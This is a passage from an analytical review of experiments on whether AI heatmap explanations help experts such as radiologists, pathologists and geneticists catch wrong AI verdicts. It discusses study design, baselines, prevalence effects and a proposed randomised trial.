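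Another objection is that the theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can explain almost any failure by deciding afterwards that the task was too easy. Before the maze experiments, the team registered two similar experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The team stopped early because there was no sign of a large effect, and later concluded, perhaps rightly, that even the long passages had been too easy to skim.

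### Searching and judging

A heatmap shortens an inspector's search for a suspicious spot, but not the work of judging it. Inspection differs in this way from solving a maze, where the search is the hard part and anyone can see whether a finished path crosses a wall.

A heatmap that shows inspectors where to look saves a smaller share of their time when most of the work is judging what they find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory worker needs eight seconds to find a suspicious spot on a circuit board and one second to judge it, while a radiologist needs ten seconds to find a faint shadow and 30 seconds to decide whether it is a lesion. A perfect heatmap that removed the search would cut the worker's time from nine seconds to one, but the radiologist's only from 40 seconds to 30. Large mazes are difficult because they are hard to search, but many scans are difficult because the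 findings are hard to judge, so the maze results don't imply that heatmaps help most with the hardest scans.

A reference image makes it easier to judge whether the AI is right. Fok and Weld draw on research into group problem-solving, which found that one member can convince the others of a right answer only if the group shares a system of concepts, has enough information, and can recognise a correct solution. With a photograph of a faultless board, even lay people meet these conditions. An X-ray may not contain enough information for anyone to be sure what a shadow is, and then no explanation of the AI's verdict can supply the missing information.

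The effect also depends on whether the fault is a single local sign or a pattern spread over the image. A heatmap can direct a radiologist to a small nodule, but if a disease changes the texture of both lungs, the radiologist already knows where to look. However, Grad-CAM is least accurate on small lesions, where showing the location would be most useful.

A short time limit makes a faster search more valuable if judging is quick. With a perfect map, the worker in the example could inspect a board in three seconds with time to spare. A radiologist with 15 seconds per X-ray couldn't finish judging the shadow even if the map led her to it at once, and she might accept the AI's verdict to save time.

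A heatmap makes some errors easier to check than others, so its benefit depends on how harmful misses are relative to false alarms. In the study by Senoner and colleagues, each of the two AIs made three false alarms and two misses. Suppose a map enables experts to catch every false alarm but no misses. If both errors are equally harmful, the map removes 60% of the harm from the AI's errors. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, it removes only 3/43, or 7%. A Grad-CAM map on a chest X-ray is closer to this hypothetical map than an anomaly map is, because an anomaly map may mark a missing part even when the board's overall score stays above the threshold.

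### A missing component and a tumour grade

The effect differs most clearly between tasks that experts can solve by knowing where to look and tasks that require more. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope and judging how aggressive the tumour looks. The standard method, the Gleason system, distinguishes growth patterns by how far the glands have lost their normal structure. The grade depends on which patterns are present and how much of the tumour each one covers.

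| | Missing capacitor | Prostate tumour grade |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the board have a fault? | Which growth patterns are there, and how much of each? |
| Standard of comparison | A photograph of a faultless board | Descriptions and examples learnt in training |
| What an ideal heatmap marks | The empty spot | The tumour, or the areas that counted most towards the grade |
| What the expert still has to judge | Whether a part belongs there | Almost everything that determines the grade |

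For the capacitor, the worker only needs to glance at the marked spot and the reference photograph. The tumour is harder to check. If 60% of the cancer shows pattern 3 and 40% shows the more aggressive pattern 4, it is in grade group 2 of five. If the proportions were reversed, it would be in grade group 3. A heatmap that covered the whole tumour would look the same in both cases. A more selective map might mark only the areas of pattern 4, but the pathologist would still have to decide whether the glands there show pattern 4 and whether they make up more than half of the cancer.

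A different kind of overlay can make this check easier. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020) describes a viewer that showed each biopsy beside a copy on which the AI had marked each predicted growth pattern in a different colour. The copy showed what the AI had found as well as where. A pathologist can check each coloured area separately and then compare the areas' sizes, which replaces one difficult judgment with several easier ones. Concept-based explanations also identify the feature the expert should check, and they seem to have suited radiologists better than heatmaps in prostate MRI.

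In the journal version of the study, the pathologists' agreement with an expert reference rose from 0.799 to 0.872 with the AI's help. This is a weighted kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. On a second set of biopsies from another laboratory, agreement rose from 0.733 to 0.786. But the pathologists also saw the AI's grade for each biopsy, and the comparison was with no AI, so the grade alone might have produced the same improvement.

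### Tasks where location is not the question

No study has varied the inspection task while keeping the people, the AI's accuracy and the type of map constant. The idea that heatmaps help when a location is easy to verify therefore remains a hypothesis. The circuit-board and X-ray experiments differed in all of these respects, and any of them could explain the difference in results. Clear evidence that heatmaps help people overrule wrong advice in tasks where location isn't the main question would count against the hypothesis.

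One such study is the brain-scan experiment with 35 neurosurgeons described earlier, which Jin, Fatehi and colleagues published as *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024). All the patients had a glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the surgeons had to grade it, so a heatmap that marked the tumour would have shown them something they already knew. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons doing the same kind of task expected heatmaps to mark the features within the tumour that distinguish one grade from another. They also prioritised some types of MRI scan over others, so a useful map would have to mark the right feature on the right scan.

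With the AI's prediction, the surgeons were right on 87.7% of scans, almost the same as the 88.0% that Jin and colleagues report for the AI alone. Adding the heatmap made little difference, as the hypothesis predicts. The p-value of 0.35 implies a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, so a large gain in overall accuracy is unlikely. But the study could have missed a useful improvement in how often surgeons correctly overruled the AI. If the AI was wrong on 12% of the scans and the heatmap helped surgeons correct another 20% of these errors, overall accuracy would have risen by only 2.4 points.

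Faces are another case where the overall pattern matters. Some genetic syndromes change facial features, and specialists often recognise them by a combination of signs. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to examine photographs of 18 faces and choose one of five syndromes or "unaffected". After they gave a first answer, 18 saw only the AI's predicted probabilities, while the other 13 also saw a saliency map and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth contributed to the prediction. The AI was wrong on about a third of the faces.

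| Change in accuracy after the AI's advice | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Obvious facial features | +13.6 points | +14.4 points |
| Subtle facial features | −2.3 points | −8.3 points |

Wrong advice did almost the same harm with and without the heatmap. The groups were small, and the difference of 0.8 points has a margin of error of about 18 points, so a substantial effect in either direction is still possible. There was also no sign that the heatmap helped more on difficult faces, although a simple reading of the maze experiments would suggest that it should. Marking the eyes doesn't make a subtle face much easier to judge.

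When the AI was wrong, the geneticists' confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale with the heatmap and by 0.06 without it. The map may have made them doubt the advice slightly more, but it didn't stop them from following it. Sümer and colleagues describe a child with Kabuki syndrome whom the AI wrongly assigned to another syndrome with a probability of 89.5%. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which can be a sign of Kabuki syndrome, but an expert on the team thought many clinicians wouldn't know this.

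In another case, the AI correctly recognised Noonan syndrome and the map highlighted the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign. Geneticists with the map improved more on this face than those without it. We would expect this if heatmaps help with a single, well-known local sign. But the team chose the two faces because the groups' results differed strongly on them, so they illustrate this explanation but do not test it.

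On a scale from −2 to +2, the geneticists who saw the heatmaps rated their usefulness at −0.44 on average, compared with +0.54 for the AI's predictions. This rating is poor even compared with earlier research. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* associates heatmaps and similar explanations more clearly with better opinions among clinicians than with better decisions.

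*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the hypothesis. The study involved eight professionals who search overnight sleep recordings for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. The recordings show brain waves, breathing and other signals as curves. An AI suggested where arousals began, either as a black box or in a transparent mode. The transparent mode marked the parts of the curves that most influenced its suggestions and showed its confidence and its threshold for reporting an arousal.

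The professionals got the AI's help either from the start or as quality control after they had scored a recording themselves. In quality control, their median performance at identifying arousals was about 30% better with the transparent mode than with the black box. Quality control also made their counts of arousals more accurate, but it took longer, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. Scorers who have already made their own decisions can concentrate on where the AI disagrees with them, and explanations may be most useful there.

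However, the 30% is weak evidence that the explanations helped. Each combination of mode and timing used a different patient's recording, and the AI happened to do better on the one with transparent quality control. It missed 11 of 209 arousals (5%) in that recording, compared with 45 of 290 (16%) in the one with black-box quality control. Scorers who accepted all its suggestions would have found a larger share of the arousals in the transparent condition even without any explanation. The transparent mode also showed confidence values, which could have helped on their own.

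The marked curves may not have been much use for verification either. Under the clinical guidelines, an arousal has to be visible in the brain waves, but abdominal movement, pulse and chest movement ranked highest in a chart of what mattered most to the AI overall. If the chart is accurate, a faithful explanation directs attention away from the signal needed to decide whether an arousal occurred. However, Kraft and colleagues warn that their method may produce artefacts in some signals.

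In surgery, the AI's answer can be a location. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from an operation on the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. An overlay outlined the important structures, and the surgeons rated five ways of adding information to it. The saliency map received the lowest average score, 3.62 out of 5, and a map of how certain the AI was about each part of the outlines received the highest, 4.18.

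The outlines were already on the screen, so the saliency map could add little about location. Surgeons commented that it showed where the AI was looking but not how confident it was. They also found that it emphasised the most obvious structures and neglected the areas between them, where a mistake is most dangerous. The certainty map marked where they might need to check the anatomy by other means, such as ultrasound. Khan and colleagues drew all the displays by hand on a single still image and measured no decisions, so the ratings show which information surgeons want, but not whether it would stop them from trusting a wrong outline.

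## How study design affects the findings

Differences in the type of explanation, the user's expertise and the inspection task may each account for part of the disagreement between experiments. Study design adds to the disagreement because researchers can report the same behaviour as a success or a failure depending on what they compare.

Suppose an AI is right on 85% of a set of X-rays, and radiologists working without it are right on 75%. When the AI shows only a score, the radiologists follow 88% of its correct verdicts and overrule 40% of its wrong ones, so they are right on 80.8% of the images. With a heatmap, they follow 90% of the correct verdicts and overrule 34% of the wrong ones, so they are right on 81.6%.

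| Comparison | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap and no AI | +6.6 points | Explainable AI makes radiologists more accurate |
| Heatmap and score-only AI | +0.8 points | Heatmaps make little difference |
| Wrong verdicts accepted with and without the map | 66% and 60% | Heatmaps increase over-reliance |
| Radiologists with the heatmap and the AI alone | −3.4 points | Radiologists make the AI's results worse |

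All four headlines would be true. The main experiments differ in which of these comparisons they allow, and in several other respects.

| Experiment | Compared with | Wrong AI outputs | Source of marks | Who saw which display | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, boards | Score only | 5 of 200, AI's own | Computed | Separate groups | Balanced accuracy |
| Senoner and colleagues, X-rays | Score only | 5 of 50, AI's own | Computed | Separate groups | Balanced accuracy |
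| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Suggestion only | 8 of 30, made up | Drawn | Separate groups | Diagnostic errors |
| Pesapane and colleagues | No AI; AI only | 60 of 200, altered | Computed | Same people, map apparently last | Biased decisions |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Prediction only | From a biased model | Computed | Separate groups | Accuracy |
| Prinster and colleagues | Typical case | 2 of 8, simulated | Drawn | Separate groups | Accuracy |
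| Kayser and colleagues | Suggestion only; text | 30%, all false alarms | Computed | Same people, all displays | Accuracy |
| Gaube and colleagues (2023) | Advice without arrows | None | Drawn | Same people, different images | Accuracy |
| Jin and colleagues | No AI; AI only | About 3 of 25 | Computed | Same people, map last | Accuracy |
| Rainey and colleagues | Own first answer | 9 of 21 | Computed | Same people, map before verdict | Accuracy |
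| Sümer and colleagues | Prediction only | About 6 of 18 | Computed | Separate groups | Change in accuracy |

Only three experiments, two by Senoner and colleagues and a small one by Sümer and colleagues, compared separate groups who used an AI with and without the heatmaps it produced, and left the AI's ordinary errors in place.

### What the heatmap is compared with

Comparing an AI with a heatmap to no AI mostly measures the value of the AI's advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 76 of the 87 studies that compared people with and without AI had positive results, so an AI with a heatmap will usually appear helpful in such a comparison.

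An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong shows how the choice of baseline can change a study's conclusion. People sorted hotel reviews and images of birds with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks. Their accuracy rose from 55% without the AI to 69% with it on the reviews, and from 81% to 90% on the birds. People did better with the AI than without it in both tasks, but on the reviews they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

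*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

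Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, compared with either people alone or the better of the two alone. The gain over people alone was 0.62 in the 142 results with an explanation and 0.65 in the 228 without one. The loss compared with the better of the two was 0.25 with an explanation and 0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

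This is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because the studies with explanations also differed from those without in their tasks, AIs and participants. The difference of 0.03 has a margin of error of roughly 0.17 if we treat the two sets of results as independent, so a small benefit is still possible, such as the slight average gain Haag found when directly comparing AI with and without explanations. The analysis measures overall performance, so people could have followed correct advice more often and overruled wrong advice less often, with the two effects cancelling out.

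In contrast, an October 2026 update found that people gained more from using generative AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). For this update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers.

The baseline is people working without AI, so a better AI could have produced the larger gain. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They also excluded simple predictive models and simulated AIs, so their update provides little evidence about heatmaps from image classifiers.

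### Wrong outputs and the marks that come with them

A greater willingness to agree with advice raises accuracy when all the advice is right, as in Gaube and colleagues' experiment with arrows, and lowers it when all the advice is wrong.

Mixing right and wrong advice solves this problem only if there are enough errors. Suppose the effect of a heatmap on the overruling rate varies between wrong verdicts with a standard deviation of $\tau$. For an average over $J$ wrong verdicts, the standard error is then at least

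$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{J}}$$

however many experts take part. If $\tau$ is 20 percentage points, five wrong verdicts give a margin of error of about 18 points, and 40 give one of about six. Recruiting more radiologists can't make up for having too few AI errors.

The findings also depend on whether the AI produced the marks. Studies that use boxes and arrows drawn by researchers can test how much a correct location helps, but they can't measure how often a real AI produces a plausible map for a wrong verdict. Studies that pair altered verdicts with unaltered maps, as Pesapane and colleagues apparently did, can't measure this either.

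### Prevalence

The share of faulty cases can change the direction of a result even if experts behave identically. Suppose a heatmap makes radiologists pass two percentage points more of the healthy X-rays but find ten points fewer of the lesions. If a share *p* of the X-rays shows a lesion, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A = 2(1-p) - 10p = 2 - 12p$$

percentage points. Accuracy falls by four points if half of the X-rays show a lesion, but rises by 0.3 points at the 14% in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues. At one lesion in 500 X-rays, the rate they cite for lung nodules, it rises by almost two points. Balanced accuracy falls by four points in every case.

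Prevalence also changes which AI errors people encounter. If there were one lesion per 500 X-rays, the X-ray AI, with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the experiment, would make about 696 false alarms and six misses in 10,000 X-rays. Only 14 of its roughly 710 alerts would be correct, compared with five out of eight in the experiment.

A hospital would probably adjust the threshold before using such an AI. Otherwise, radiologists might soon learn to dismiss its alerts, with or without a heatmap.

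### Order of conditions and knowledge of the AI

When the same people use every display, a fixed order mixes the effect of the heatmap with the effect of practice. Suppose practice adds three points to accuracy between sessions and the heatmap adds nothing. If everyone sees the heatmap last, it will appear to raise accuracy by three points. If half the participants see it first, it will appear to lower their accuracy by three points, and the average effect across both groups will correctly be zero.

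Reversing the order can't remove every after-effect, because people who have learnt where an AI tends to fail from the maps may remember this once the maps are gone. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more participants. The order of the images matters too, because people tire and learn during a session. Senoner and colleagues showed the circuit boards in random order and the X-rays in forward or reverse order, chosen at random.

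Participants were not told how accurate the AI was, which may have increased the benefit of the heatmaps. Factory workers who saw the AI's scores without heatmaps rejected 6.5% of its correct verdicts. If they had known that the AI was right on 97.5% of the boards, they might have accepted more of its correct verdicts, leaving less room for heatmaps to improve their decisions. A factory that tells its workers how reliable the AI is may therefore benefit less from heatmaps than the experiment suggests.

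### Self-report and behaviour

Many studies ask clinicians what they think of an explanation without testing how they use it. Din and colleagues' systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (May 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence. It covers 51 studies, with a median of ten clinicians per study, and counts how many of the studies that explicitly measured an outcome had a positive result.

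| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Preference for an explanation | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The review's six safety studies tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Six studies are too few for a reliable percentage. Even if each had a 70% chance of a positive result, two or fewer would be positive about 7% of the time. Neither positive result came from an ordinary heatmap, so the review contains no evidence that heatmaps protect clinicians from wrong predictions. The study in which heatmaps reduced biased decisions in mammography appeared in 2026, after the review's search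 had ended.

Favourable opinions are also easier to collect. One of the largest studies in the review surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and clarity, but it couldn't establish whether the explanations changed their diagnoses. In 21 of the 51 studies, the only evaluation was a visual check of the maps by specialists or a questionnaire for clinicians.

Measures of behaviour can mislead too. In a study by Bergomi and colleagues, ten clinicians complied with 86% of the AI's predictions. Din and colleagues treat this in their review as a sign of uncritical acceptance, which it would be if the predictions were wrong. But the review describes the figure once as compliance on deliberately wrong cases and once as compliance across all types of explanation. The study also had no group that saw no explanation, so it can't show that explanations caused the compliance.

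Overall accuracy may not show how often people change their answers. The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours got about seven more of 875 readings right when they saw a heatmap after the AI's prediction. According to Din and colleagues, 31% of the changes the surgeons made because of the explanation were wrong. If every change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, they changed only about 18 readings, or 2%, which suggests they seldom acted on the heatmap.

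### Limits of the systematic review

Din and colleagues searched five databases up to 17 November 2025 and screened 5,687 records. They judged the studies too different for a meta-analysis and classified each study's results as positive, mixed, neutral or negative. In the resulting counts, a study of six clinicians has the same weight as one of 45.

The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, so the ratings partly reflect sample size. (The reported counts of low-, moderate- and high-risk studies add up to 52, one more than the number of studies.) A study could also get a low-risk rating without testing whether explanations help, as a survey of 97 clinicians did.

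The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped screen the records and extract data from full texts. The team checked its decisions, but acknowledges that its output could have influenced their interpretations. Some of their judgments are questionable:

- They list the neurosurgeons' improvement among the positive effects on decisions, although most of it came from the AI's prediction alone. The 23 positive results for decisions therefore include at least one that mainly reflects the AI.
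- They describe the geneticists in the study by Sümer and colleagues as favourable to saliency maps, although these geneticists gave the heatmaps a negative average rating for usefulness.
- They single out the randomised study of counterfactual images as the most rigorous, although its participants were lay people and the review was meant to cover clinicians.

The review also leaves out important experiments. Its reference list doesn't include the study by Senoner and colleagues, which used computed heatmaps with 113 radiologists and appeared almost a year before the search ended. The reason may be that the search terms included "surveys" and "questionnaires", neither of which appears in that study's abstract. The experiments by Kayser and colleagues and by Chanda and colleagues are missing too.

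Din and colleagues excluded explanations that researchers had designed by hand. This rule removed the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, although the review discusses it separately. The rule makes sense for judging real AI explanations, but it excludes experiments that isolate the effect of a marked location. The review's claim that clinical research on explainable AI lacks randomised controlled trials is therefore too strong, because randomised experiments with radiologists exist, although they used archived images and did not track patient outcomes.

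### Heatmaps in an emergency department

Evidence from everyday practice is scarcer. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes how radiologists and emergency physicians at UC San Diego Health used an AI during the first wave of the pandemic. The AI was trained on 22,000 annotations by radiologists and overlaid each chest X-ray with a colour map of the probability of pneumonia.

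Din and colleagues report that the 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the AI was highly accurate. Albert Hsiao, a co-author of the study, gives a more positive account in ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department*, saying that emergency doctors found the algorithm useful in a quarter of their patients. If he means the same deployment, both accounts can be true, because a physician may find it useful to have a diagnosis confirmed.

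The deployment is good evidence that an accurate AI with a coloured map can have little effect on diagnoses in a busy department. It is much weaker evidence about heatmaps as explanations, because nobody used the same AI without the map. Din and colleagues classify the map as Grad-CAM, but it showed the probability of pneumonia, so it may have been the AI's output rather than an explanation of it. Unchanged diagnoses are not necessarily a failure, since physicians who had already reached the right diagnosis had no reason to change it.

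The review reports more favourable results from two 2025 deployments. Liu and colleagues found that real-time explainable AI made the grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound more accurate at three centres. In Bashir and colleagues' study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals assessed explanations for fetal growth scans and judged them useful in about three quarters of cases. These explanations referred to anatomical landmarks and image quality, so the result may not apply to heatmaps. As the review describes them, neither result separates the benefit of an explanation from that of the AI's advice.

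### A trial to separate checking from acceptance

To test whether a heatmap helps experts check the AI or just makes them agree with it, researchers could randomly assign experts to three groups. The first would see only the AI's verdict, in words. The second would also see the real heatmap, and the third would see the verdict with an uninformative map, such as one computed from a network with randomised settings. If the uninformative map increased agreement as much as the real one, the increase would come from persuasion. If only the real map helped experts overrule wrong verdicts, they would be using the information in it.

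Experts may recognise uninformative maps as nonsense and lose trust in the AI, so a pilot study could test how plausible the maps look. A fourth group could see the verdict with an arrow at the heatmap's hottest point instead of the map, which would show whether experts need the coloured map or only the location. All groups should know how often the AI misses lesions and raises false alarms.

The images should include at least 40 of the AI's own errors, both misses and false alarms, each with the heatmap the AI produced for it. Each group of ten experts would then make 400 decisions about wrong verdicts, just enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the overruling rate from 50% to 60% if all decisions were independent. Because decisions by the same person or about the same image tend to be alike, the trial would need considerably more experts.

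Signal detection theory, a standard method for separating people's ability to tell two things apart from their general tendency to say yes, provides suitable outcomes. Let *F* be the following rate, *O* the overruling rate, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Discrimination *d′* and readiness to accept *a* are then

$$d' = z(F) + z(O), \qquad a = \frac{z(F) - z(O)}{2}$$

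Better checking raises *d′*, while greater acceptance raises *a*. The average rates from Senoner and colleagues allow a rough illustration.

| | *d′*, score only | *d′*, heatmap | *a*, score only | *a*, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Radiologists | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The heatmap mainly helped the workers tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, while it mainly made the radiologists more willing to accept verdicts in general, which is consistent with the sums of the two rates. These estimates are very uncertain because each experiment included only five wrong verdicts. A trial with 40 wrong verdicts could make them much more precise.

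Participants who agree with the AI may have reached the same answer on their own, so a random half of each group should give a first answer before seeing its advice. Comparing the two halves would also show whether answering first changes how people respond. A second set of images with realistic rates of lesions and AI errors could test whether the results hold under normal conditions.

Researchers might want to narrow down the displays before recruiting scarce specialists. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether AI models that process text and images can stand in for human participants and rank explanations, including a control with no explanation. They show that a model is guaranteed to rank two explanations correctly if its errors in predicting people's results for each differ by less than the true difference between the explanations. This condition is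 hard to meet when two displays differ by only a few percentage points, and Kenny and colleagues don't recommend using models as a replacement for human testing.

The trial should also last longer than one session. None of the 51 studies in the review by Din and colleagues examined whether clinicians learn over time when to trust an AI, or whether they stop looking at its explanations. Repeating the test after several months of use would show whether experts still check the heatmap.
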